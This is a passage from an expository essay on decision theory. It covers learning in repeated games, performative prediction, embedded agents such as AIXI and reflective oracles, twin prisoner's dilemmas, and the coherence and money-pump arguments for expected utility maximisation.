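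If both play a definite side, one of them has predicted badly, as before. So for both to predict well, at least one must be randomising. Suppose it is Ben, and he thinks Ann will play heads with a probability of 0.127. As an exact optimiser, he will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility for him:

0.127 × U(buy cone) + 0.873 × U(eat chips) = 0.127 × U(drink Coke) + 0.873 × U(buy shake)

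If his utilities could have been any numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation is zero. A different prediction would give a different equation, but he could have reached only finitely many predictions, because only finitely many sequences of moves could have led up to today. The probability that any of these predictions produces an exact tie is therefore also zero. So every day, at least one player is predicting badly.

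This argument is for players who care only about today's prize. Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of patience, under these conditions:

- The game has two players and finitely many moves. Before any adjustment to the payoffs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every Nash equilibrium gives every move some probability.
- Before play begins, small random amounts from a continuous distribution change the payoffs. The players know the distribution, but each learns only her own payoffs.
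- Both players maximise expected utility exactly, and they learn about each other only from the moves they see.

If the random amounts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict how others will play, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Unlike Nachbar's theorem, which concerned a particular kind of belief, this result holds for any beliefs and any method of learning.

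### What the theorems leave open

These results don't show that Ann and Ben will do badly. Nachbar says only that nothing rules failure out, not that it is likely. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player estimates the chance of heads tomorrow from how often the other has played heads so far. When both do this in matching pennies, heads and tails each come up about half the time, and each player wins on about half the days. Neither tosses a coin, though each wrongly comes to believe that the other does. On average the players still do as well as two people who toss coins, and Foster and Young point out that the play may look like equilibrium to an outside observer.

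Fictitious play works less well in other games. In some, play goes round in cycles that an outsider would spot at once but the players never notice. Even players who want to coordinate can fail to. If Ann and Ben both win by matching, consider the same three policies as before, and start on different sides, they may each switch to the other's first move and never match. Nachbar notes that real people might simply talk to each other.

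The theorems show that players with broad enough beliefs don't always learn to predict each other just by updating and optimising. In the three-policy example, Ann did nothing wrong by the standards of expected utility theory. She maximised her expected utility every day, but lost every day after the first. She lost because of her initial credences, which have to fit an opponent who has credences about her.

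### Settling for nearly the best

Foster and Young's argument depends on an exact tie, so it may fail if players accept choices that are only nearly the best. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will play heads with a probability of 0.51. She then expects to win 2 cents on average by playing heads and to lose 2 cents by playing tails. An exact optimiser would always play heads, but a slightly careless player might do so only 55% of the time, which would cost her less than 2 cents a day by her own estimate. If Ann plays this way, her behaviour changes gradually as her credences change, so Ben can learn to predict it. According to *Belief Learning*, a version of fictitious play with nearly best responses leads to approximate equilibrium in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, including matching pennies.

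In *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium*, Noguchi (2015) constructs a single set of initial beliefs that leads players to an approximate equilibrium in any repeated game whose payoffs have been slightly perturbed. This result is compatible with Nachbar's theorem, which rules out beliefs with a certain combination of properties but doesn't rule out reaching equilibrium.

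In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young describe players who hold one hypothesis about their opponent at a time, test it against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. They play nearly best responses to their current hypothesis. Such a player would probably have dropped her hypothesis about Ben's coin long before the twentieth tails. She would also have broken Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian can't adopt a hypothesis that she initially gave zero probability.

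In a related method, Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that players who do this reach approximate equilibrium even if they don't know what game they are playing, provided the game is computable. The paper uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that includes every computable policy as well as best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class, so its members can have a grain of truth about one another. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that also predict themselves, which leads to what they call embedded equilibria. In both cases, a computer can only approximate the policies, and there is no way to tell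 how close it has come.

### Learning without a model of the opponent

Ann could also stop predicting Ben and instead follow a rule based on regret, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described in 2000. Suppose Ann played heads yesterday. She has played heads on 100 of the 200 days so far, winning on 40 and losing on 60, so she lost $20 on those days. If she had played tails on those days instead, she would have gained $20. Her regret is this $40 difference averaged over all 200 days, or 20 cents a day. She now switches to tails with a probability proportional to her regret, say 5%, and otherwise plays heads again.

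If both players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, though they may not settle on one. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a referee had picked a combination of moves at random and privately told each player her part, and nobody could gain by disobeying. Traffic lights work much like this. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium makes the four combinations of moves equally common, so each player wins half the time.

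Ann doesn't maximise expected utility when she follows this rule, since she has no credences about what Ben will do tomorrow. Expected utility still defines the equilibrium that she and Ben approach, but it doesn't describe how they reach it. The result is also only about averages, and play from day to day may never settle. *Belief Learning* cites a later theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which shows that any learning rule fails to reach equilibrium play in some games if it has limited memory and doesn't depend directly on the other player's payoffs.

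### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predictions can also defeat themselves when nobody is playing a game. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument with a graph that plots each forecast against the outcome it causes, both from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true.

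That forecast may still be hard to find. Suppose a traffic service predicts how full a bridge will be, and that for forecasts near 50% the traffic turns out to be 125% minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% comes true. But if the service starts with a forecast of 52% and keeps revising it to match the traffic that results, its forecasts move further from 50% each time, to 47%, then 54.5%, then 43.25%.

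Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning, where engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest batch. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

θ_PS = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)), over all models θ

Here D(θ_PS) is the distribution of data after people have reacted to the model θ_PS, and Risk is a model's average error on that data. Retraining a stable model would not change it.

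In one of their examples, with numbers and a setting added, a video site forecasts the chance that a fan will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently if the forecast is high. Suppose the share of fans who watch is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. With a forecast of 50%, 70% of fans watch, so the site retrains and forecasts 70%. Now 74% watch, and after the next round 74.8% do. The forecasts approach 75%, which is the stable point because 60% plus a fifth of 75% is 75%.

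| Forecast | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.183 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error, the outcome must change by less than the forecast does. Retraining therefore works for the videos, where the outcome changes a fifth as much as the forecast, and fails for the bridge, where it changes one and a half times as much.

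Engineers have some ways to avoid this. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier models as well as the latest one reaches stable points in a broader class of problems. For instance, if the traffic service based each forecast on the average traffic after its last two forecasts, its forecasts would settle at 50%.

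Sometimes no stable point exists. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. This has the same structure as matching pennies, with the forecaster as Ann and the public as Ben.

A stable forecast may also be a poor one. In the table, a forecast of 83% is too high, but it has a lower average error than the stable forecast because it pushes more fans to watch, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The difference in error is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasts can match the probabilities of the outcomes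 exactly and still explain none of the variation between them. For example, a forecast of 50% for everybody might come true without helping to tell people apart.

Expected utility theory can handle all this if the forecaster treats publishing a forecast as an act and knows how people will respond to it. But the video site can get this interactive knowledge only by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens. When it publishes 75%, each day's data match the forecast and give it no reason to think that 83% would do better. To find out, the site would have to publish a forecast that conflicts with its own data.

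## Can the theory be rebuilt for an agent that is part of its world?

A forecaster whose forecasts change people's behaviour has to predict the effects of its own acts. Any physical agent is in a similar position, because its decisions are events in the world it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant used Emmy, who lives inside her world, to show how such an agent differs from Alexei, who plays a video game from outside. They divide the difficulty of understanding Emmy into four problems, which they regard as parts of a single one:

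- Decision theory: how Emmy can choose, when her choice is just another fact about her world.
- Embedded world-models: how she can represent a world that is larger than she is.
- Robust delegation: how she can trust a more capable successor, such as her own future self, to pursue her goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

The problems of choice and of world-models bear most directly on expected utility theory.

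### Five dollars or ten

Alexei can treat his game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and pick the press with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is part of her world. To illustrate this problem, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 or a $10 bill.

Suppose the agent knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the $5. To work out what it would get by taking the $10, it might use the standard formula for conditional credence:

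Cr(outcome given act) = Cr(outcome and act) / Cr(act)

Its credence in taking the $10 is zero, so it would have to divide by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose a program can read its own code and searches for proofs about how much it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement it might try to prove is "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

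If this statement had a proof, the program would, given enough time, find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program would not have taken the $10. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the program can prove this about itself. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", the statement does have a proof. The program therefore finds a proof and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the proof is logically correct.

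An agent that was slightly uncertain about its own actions would avoid dividing by zero, but it could still reason badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because an agent with damaged circuits would do many other foolish things. Always going left for that reason is a mistake, and it prevents the agent from ever finding out what was on the right.

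Designers could make the agent act randomly at occasional moments it can't predict, so that it learns the consequences of each act. But doing something rarely and at random may have different consequences from doing it habitually. For example, an employer who is an excellent judge of character might hire a security guard who will very rarely steal by accident, but would never hire one who steals whenever he would gain from it.

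People have no trouble taking $10 over $5. Someone might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5" and still see that taking it would leave her with less money. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory that explains how she does this, though they aren't worried that machines will take the smaller amount. The usual theories stop working once the agent's own choice is part of the model.

### Can people predict what they are about to choose?

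Some philosophers would reject the first step of this puzzle because they deny that someone making a decision should have any credence about what she will decide. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such credences play no role in the decision, because a decision maker picks the act she likes best, however likely she was to pick it.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She can take the bet and order red, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $10 for it. If her credence is the rate at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will order red. But then white is no longer a real possibility for her, and the rules of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi thinks a credence about her own choice is useless to her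 while she is choosing, though not incoherent.

Rabinowicz disputes this in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), arguing that a diner with any doubt that she will order red should be wary of paying $10 for a bet that returns at most $10. Levi replies that, by assumption, she can simply take the bet and order red.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, denies that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice can likewise affect the choice. He also points out that people learn about their decisions while they are making them. Someone with two job offers may think she has become more likely to accept one when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even though she is still undecided. And a ban on credences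 about one's own choices would also rule out some credences about other people's choices. If she had a twin who she believed would choose as she does, she could have no credence about the twin's choice either.

Vavova (2016) replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price say that the view has a valid core and that the dispute is partly about words. Levi and Spohn seem right that an agent has no reason to perform an act just because the act is likely. But an embedded agent has other uses for predictions about itself. What it should do today may depend on what it will do tomorrow, and other agents may be trying to predict it too.

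### Choosing before seeing the card

When others can predict an agent, the agent may do better by choosing a whole policy in advance. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. Bob does best by stating his true probability, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

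If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. If she never shows her cards, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. So before she draws, she stands to lose 50 cents on average if she shows low cards, but only 25 cents if she never shows any.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned anything, so Alice would hide her low card. The agent still maximises expected utility, but over policies instead of single acts. But Alice's earlier self has to foresee everything she might observe and compare every way of responding to it. With two acts and thirty possible observations, she has more than a billion policies to compare. An embedded agent will also think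 of possibilities that never occurred to its earlier self.

### Why AIXI has no true hypothesis about itself

Emmy is too small to hold a full model of her world, and the model she has can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove the map wrong.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is uncomputable, so a world that contains it is not one of the computable environments it considers. If two AIXIs share a world, neither has a true hypothesis about it. They lack this "grain of truth", so the theorems that would guarantee that they predict each other accurately don't apply.

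AIXI's predictions still have a guarantee in such a world. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1/1000 in some computable method of prediction. Then the probability AIXI gives to any sequence of events, however long, is at least 1/1000 of the probability the method gives it. This limits how much worse AIXI's predictions can be than the method's, even when all its hypotheses are false. But its credences may swing back and forth forever, it may be wrong about what causes what, and the known proofs that it chooses well all assume that it has a true hypothesis.

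Demski and Garrabrant's main complaint, however, is that AIXI defines rationality using an agent far bigger than the world it acts in, which no embedded agent can be.

### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

In the previous game of matching pennies, Ann won if the coins matched and Ben won if they didn't. Suppose Ann and Ben are now programs, and each runs the other to see what it will play. Ann runs Ben, which runs Ann again, and so on forever, so neither ever plays.

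The reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, prevents this. In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions no program could answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it. Questions about programs that do use it require a stronger oracle, and so on. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use it. One can ask it whether a program's chance of producing a certain output is greater than some number, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

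Suppose Ann asks the oracle whether Ben's chance of playing heads is greater than a half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Ben asks the same about Ann, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If the oracle always told Ann yes, she would always play heads, so it would have to tell Ben yes, and he would play tails. Ann's answer would then be wrong. Always telling Ann no fails in the same way. But if the oracle tells each player yes half the time, each plays heads with a probability of exactly a half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. This is the Nash equilibrium. The oracle can produce it because its answers depend on both programs at once, whereas Foster and Young's players could use only each other's past moves.

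Theorists have used this device to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include every program that can consult the oracle. This reflective AIXI is itself such a program, so it can have true hypotheses about worlds that contain it. Some reflective oracles are also limit computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has done so. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The one serious limitation they see is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

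### One sequence for acts and observations

Wyeth and Hutter also examine a more direct way to put AIXI into its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts its observations and treats its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and observations as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it, so each action it takes becomes evidence about which program is running the world. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but had not proved it.

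Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They show that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive level. One likely reason is that joint AIXI gives more credence to hypotheses that predicted its acts, even if they predict its rewards poorly.

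Joint AIXI's probabilities, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them at every step to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any computable environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result is limited because it relies on acts that an adversary would pick. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's acts, like AIXI's, come from a process that none of its hypotheses describes. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such acts itself, so it may behave well.

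### Playing against a copy

Treating one's own act as evidence matters most when the world contains something that reasons the way the agent does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against a copy of itself and cares only about its own payoff, shown below.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory, of which Richard Jeffrey's theory is the standard version, weights each outcome by how probable it is given the act. Let p be the chance that the two choices match, whichever act the agent picks. Then

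EU(cooperate) = 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

EU(defect) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better if 7p is greater than 5, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance of a match is above 5/7, about 71%. If the chance is 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. With an unrelated opponent who is equally likely to do either, p is 50%, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

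A causal decision theorist will defect even against a twin that is a perfect copy of her. She thinks her choice has no effect on the twin's, so her credence that the twin will cooperate should be the same whichever act she is considering. Defecting gains 2 if the twin cooperates and 1 if it defects. Seeing a doctor is evidence of illness, but cancelling the appointment doesn't make a person healthier. Similarly, cooperating would be evidence that the twin will cooperate, but it wouldn't cause the twin to do so.

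An evidential theorist can answer that the patient already knows her symptoms, so cancelling would tell her nothing new about her health. The twins are different, because neither knows what the other will do until it has made its own decision. The evidential theorist can also point out that two copies who reason evidentially get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist will reply that each causal reasoner faced a twin who defected, and did as well as anyone could against that twin.

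Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theorist. They think causal decision theory is right for an agent that is separate from the system it acts on. But when the agent is part of the world, they argue, its act and its twin's act come from similar processes, and treating one of them as an intervention from outside ignores information. This is a good argument for using the agent's act to predict the twin's, but it less clearly shows how the agent should choose. A causal theorist can agree that the act is excellent evidence about the twin and still deny that being evidence of a good outcome is a reason to do it. Many AI agents already run on copies of the same model, which makes the twin case more realistic than it may seem.

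### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory on the evidential approach. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else. The agent revises its credences after its own acts as well as after its observations. The expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ_λ Cr(λ given a) × V(a, λ)

where λ is a universe and V(a, λ) is how well things go in that universe once the agent has done a. The formula for the umbrella had the same form, except that the walker's credence in rain did not depend on whether she took the umbrella. An embedded best response is a policy that does best on this kind of calculation over the agent's whole future.

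The calculation works only if the agent gives every act a positive probability, however sure it is of what it will do. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty, and it prevents the division by zero in the problem of the two bills. The agent predicts its own acts, but when it plans all the way ahead, it ignores these predictions as it compares its options, much as Spohn and Levi would advise. A simpler version plans only a few steps ahead and relies on its predictions of its own acts for the later steps.

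When several of these agents interact, they can reach a subjective embedded equilibrium. This requires two things:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

The beliefs can include "if I cooperate, my twin will too", so mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of this kind, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

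The convergence theorem applies to agents who play the same game repeatedly, see every move and know their own payoffs. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, the agents almost certainly come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If an agent thinks its own policy carries no information about anyone else's, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, and the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibrium.

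A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this can happen. Two copies play the dilemma above repeatedly without knowing that they are copies, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence of 1/100 that the other is a copy, and assumes that an unrelated player would be equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. Both begin by defecting. Copies always make the same choice, while unrelated players would match only half the time, so every round doubles the odds each assigns to the other being a copy.

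| Matching rounds so far | Credence that the other is a copy | Chance of a match in the next round | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | defect |
| 6 | 39% | 70% | defect |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | cooperate |

The chance of a match first exceeds 5/7 after seven rounds, so both cooperate from the eighth round on.

Other starting beliefs can prevent this. If the agent thinks an unrelated opponent might always defect, it would expect a long run of mutual defection with that opponent too, so the run eventually stops being evidence of a copy. Meulemans and colleagues work out the condition for cooperation in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose each twin believes that an unrelated opponent has a 25% chance of being someone who keeps defecting for as long as the twin does. The twins then learn to cooperate only if each starts out more than 20% confident that the other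 is a copy. Otherwise they defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses, like AIXI's, favours the cooperative outcome, because a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents. But many possible agents differ from any given agent. The preference therefore makes an identical agent more probable than any particular different one, but not necessarily more probable than all the different ones combined.

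### What the rebuilt theory costs

An agent in a subjective embedded equilibrium can be wrong forever about acts it never tries. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For instance, the agent might believe that departing from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs and never learns otherwise. This is the same mistake as always taking the left path for fear of cosmic rays. The grain of uncertainty therefore lets an agent compare its options but doesn't ensure that the comparison is sensible.

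The result also makes the theory less useful for predicting behaviour. Bales pointed out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of utility function. In the new theory, strange enough beliefs can make any behaviour maximise expected utility even if the agent's goal is fixed. Random experiments would eventually correct such beliefs, but the experiments could also destroy the agent.

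The convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, and Nachbar showed that this is hard to achieve when agents learn about one another. Meulemans and colleagues guarantee it with either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's predictions. A reflective oracle can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish running. The new oracle avoids this, but all agents who use it must start with the same credences and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. No computer could run either version exactly.

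Demski and Garrabrant defend the use of models that nobody could run, because studying an impractical program can help a computer scientist understand something that also matters for practical ones. But they add that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. That seems to be a problem here. Emmy is hard to understand both because she can think about herself and because she is smaller than her world. Reflective oracles help with self-reference, but they do so by giving her unlimited computing power. Logical induction assumes limited computing power, but it is a theory of credences, not of choice.

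The work on reflective oracles shows that an idealised expected utility maximiser could consistently be part of the world it models, which answers critics who say this is impossible. It does much less to answer those who stress skill and context, and who asked for an agent that works out what matters as it goes along. Lucy Suchman's navigator from Truk found his way by responding to wind and waves that he couldn't have described beforehand. The theory so far allows for many more possibilities than before, but they still have to be specified in advance. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues, for example, has a fixed, finite set of possible acts and another of possible observations, and its rewards arrive as numbers. It can be unsure what an act will lead to, but never what its options are. It would also learn nothing by turning a Tetris piece that it could already see in full.

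In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further, describing an agent that is only a string of bits within the computation that makes up its world, with no fixed boundary around it. Demski and Garrabrant object that this still relies on a designer who surveys the world from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

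## Does avoiding sure losses force an agent to maximise expected utility?

Rebuilding expected utility theory for agents inside their world would matter less if capable agents had no reason to obey it. Many AI safety researchers have thought that they do have a reason, which is that an agent that breaks the axioms can lose things it values for nothing. An early version comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems that improve themselves will converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described in his work on economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline, the argument runs as follows:

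1. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such trades.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will obey the axioms and act as if it maximised expected utility.

Reasoning of this kind goes by the name of a coherence argument.

### A penny a trade

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example of Omohundro's. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

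Suppose an agent starts with an apple. It prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and it will pay a penny to swap its fruit for one it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
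| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | apple | cherry | 1 cent |
| 2 | cherry | banana | 2 cents |
| 3 | banana | apple | 3 cents |

After a thousand rounds it will have the same apple and $30 less.

An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid a sure loss by reasoning backwards. It foresees that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with the apple and three cents less. It prefers to keep the cherry, so it stops after the first trade, having paid a penny for something it likes better than the apple.

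But an exploiter can get round this by changing the offers, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The exploiter now makes three different offers in turn and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for the banana.
3. Swap the apple for the cherry.

The agent would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would leave it with the cherry. It prefers the banana to the cherry, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave it with the banana, but it would rather have the apple and be a penny poorer. So it pays the penny, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

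Gustafsson gives a similar pump against agents that violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second choice is the first with the same one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options. The agent holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for $3 million. An exploiter says that if the ticket leads to the toss, he will offer $1 million in place of it. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It likes that less than its current ticket, so it pays him a small fee to withdraw the offer.

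Gustafsson wants to show that such preferences are irrational, so he doesn't need to claim that anyone will ever make these offers. He holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation. Someone predicting how machines will behave can't so easily ignore how likely the offers are.

### What the theorems say

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. By this he meant that no theorem says an agent is liable to end up with less than it could have had unless its preferences fit expected utility theory. He went through the results that people usually cite:

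- The representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, say nothing about losses.
- Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They constrain its credences but not its preferences.
- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities. It doesn't concern preferences either.
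- The complete class theorem does connect losses with expected utility. Roughly, if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in the rest, then the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of credences. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

A commenter in the later debate showed that a simple version of the last result needs a further assumption. Suppose an agent can bet $1 on heads, bet $1 on tails, or pass, and a winning bet returns $3. Neither bet is better than passing in every case, because each loses $1 if the coin lands the other way. Yet passing never maximises expected utility, because a bet on whichever side the agent thinks more likely gains at least 50 cents on average. The result holds again if the agent can pick its bet at random, which gains an average of 50 cents whichever way the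 coin lands. But this assumes that the agent cares about averages, which is part of what the argument is meant to show.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with his own short theorem that, roughly, an agent with a fixed price for every swap can avoid money pumps only if it has no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility. Shah also thinks that leaving out some of a theorem's assumptions when explaining it in plain English is a minor fault. Thornley answers that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is meant to establish. He seems right, so the argument needs a separate money pump for completeness.

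### An egg and a wedding album

Completeness says that, of any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but it isn't indifferent either. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, just as it would prefer one of two identical piles of cash if a dollar were added to it. But the agent still has no preference when the dollar is added to the egg, so Thornley says that it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

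No utility function can represent this gap. If the egg had the same utility as the album, and the album had the same utility as the egg plus a dollar, then the egg would have the same utility with or without the dollar. But the agent prefers the egg with the dollar.

Suppose the agent has the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The same person then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent may accept this too, since it doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. It would then have the egg it started with, but one dollar less.

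Thornley replies that nothing forces the agent to accept both offers. It can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as they are transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance. That could happen only if everything still available were worse than something the agent had declined, and an agent that planned ahead would have avoided that position. Yudkowsky had objected that an exploiter can swap the agent's goods in whichever direction suits him, because an agent with no preference won't refuse, but the rule gives the agent a reason to refuse.

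Gustafsson gives a more elaborate pump that doesn't depend on the agent happening to choose badly. The agent again starts with the egg, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses, it may end up with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | egg, $1 poorer | egg, $2 poorer; or album |
| 2 | egg, $2 poorer | album |
| 3 | album | album, $1 poorer; or egg |
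| 4 | album, $1 poorer | egg |

The agent works backwards from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore cost it a dollar and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. It might accept or refuse the second. If it refused the first, it could then end up with the egg but $2 poorer instead of $1, and it couldn't get anything it prefers. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg it could have kept for free.

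Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that had refused the album wouldn't then pay a dollar for it, so it could safely refuse the third offer. It also wouldn't pay $2 to keep the egg after refusing to pay $1, so it could safely refuse the first offer.

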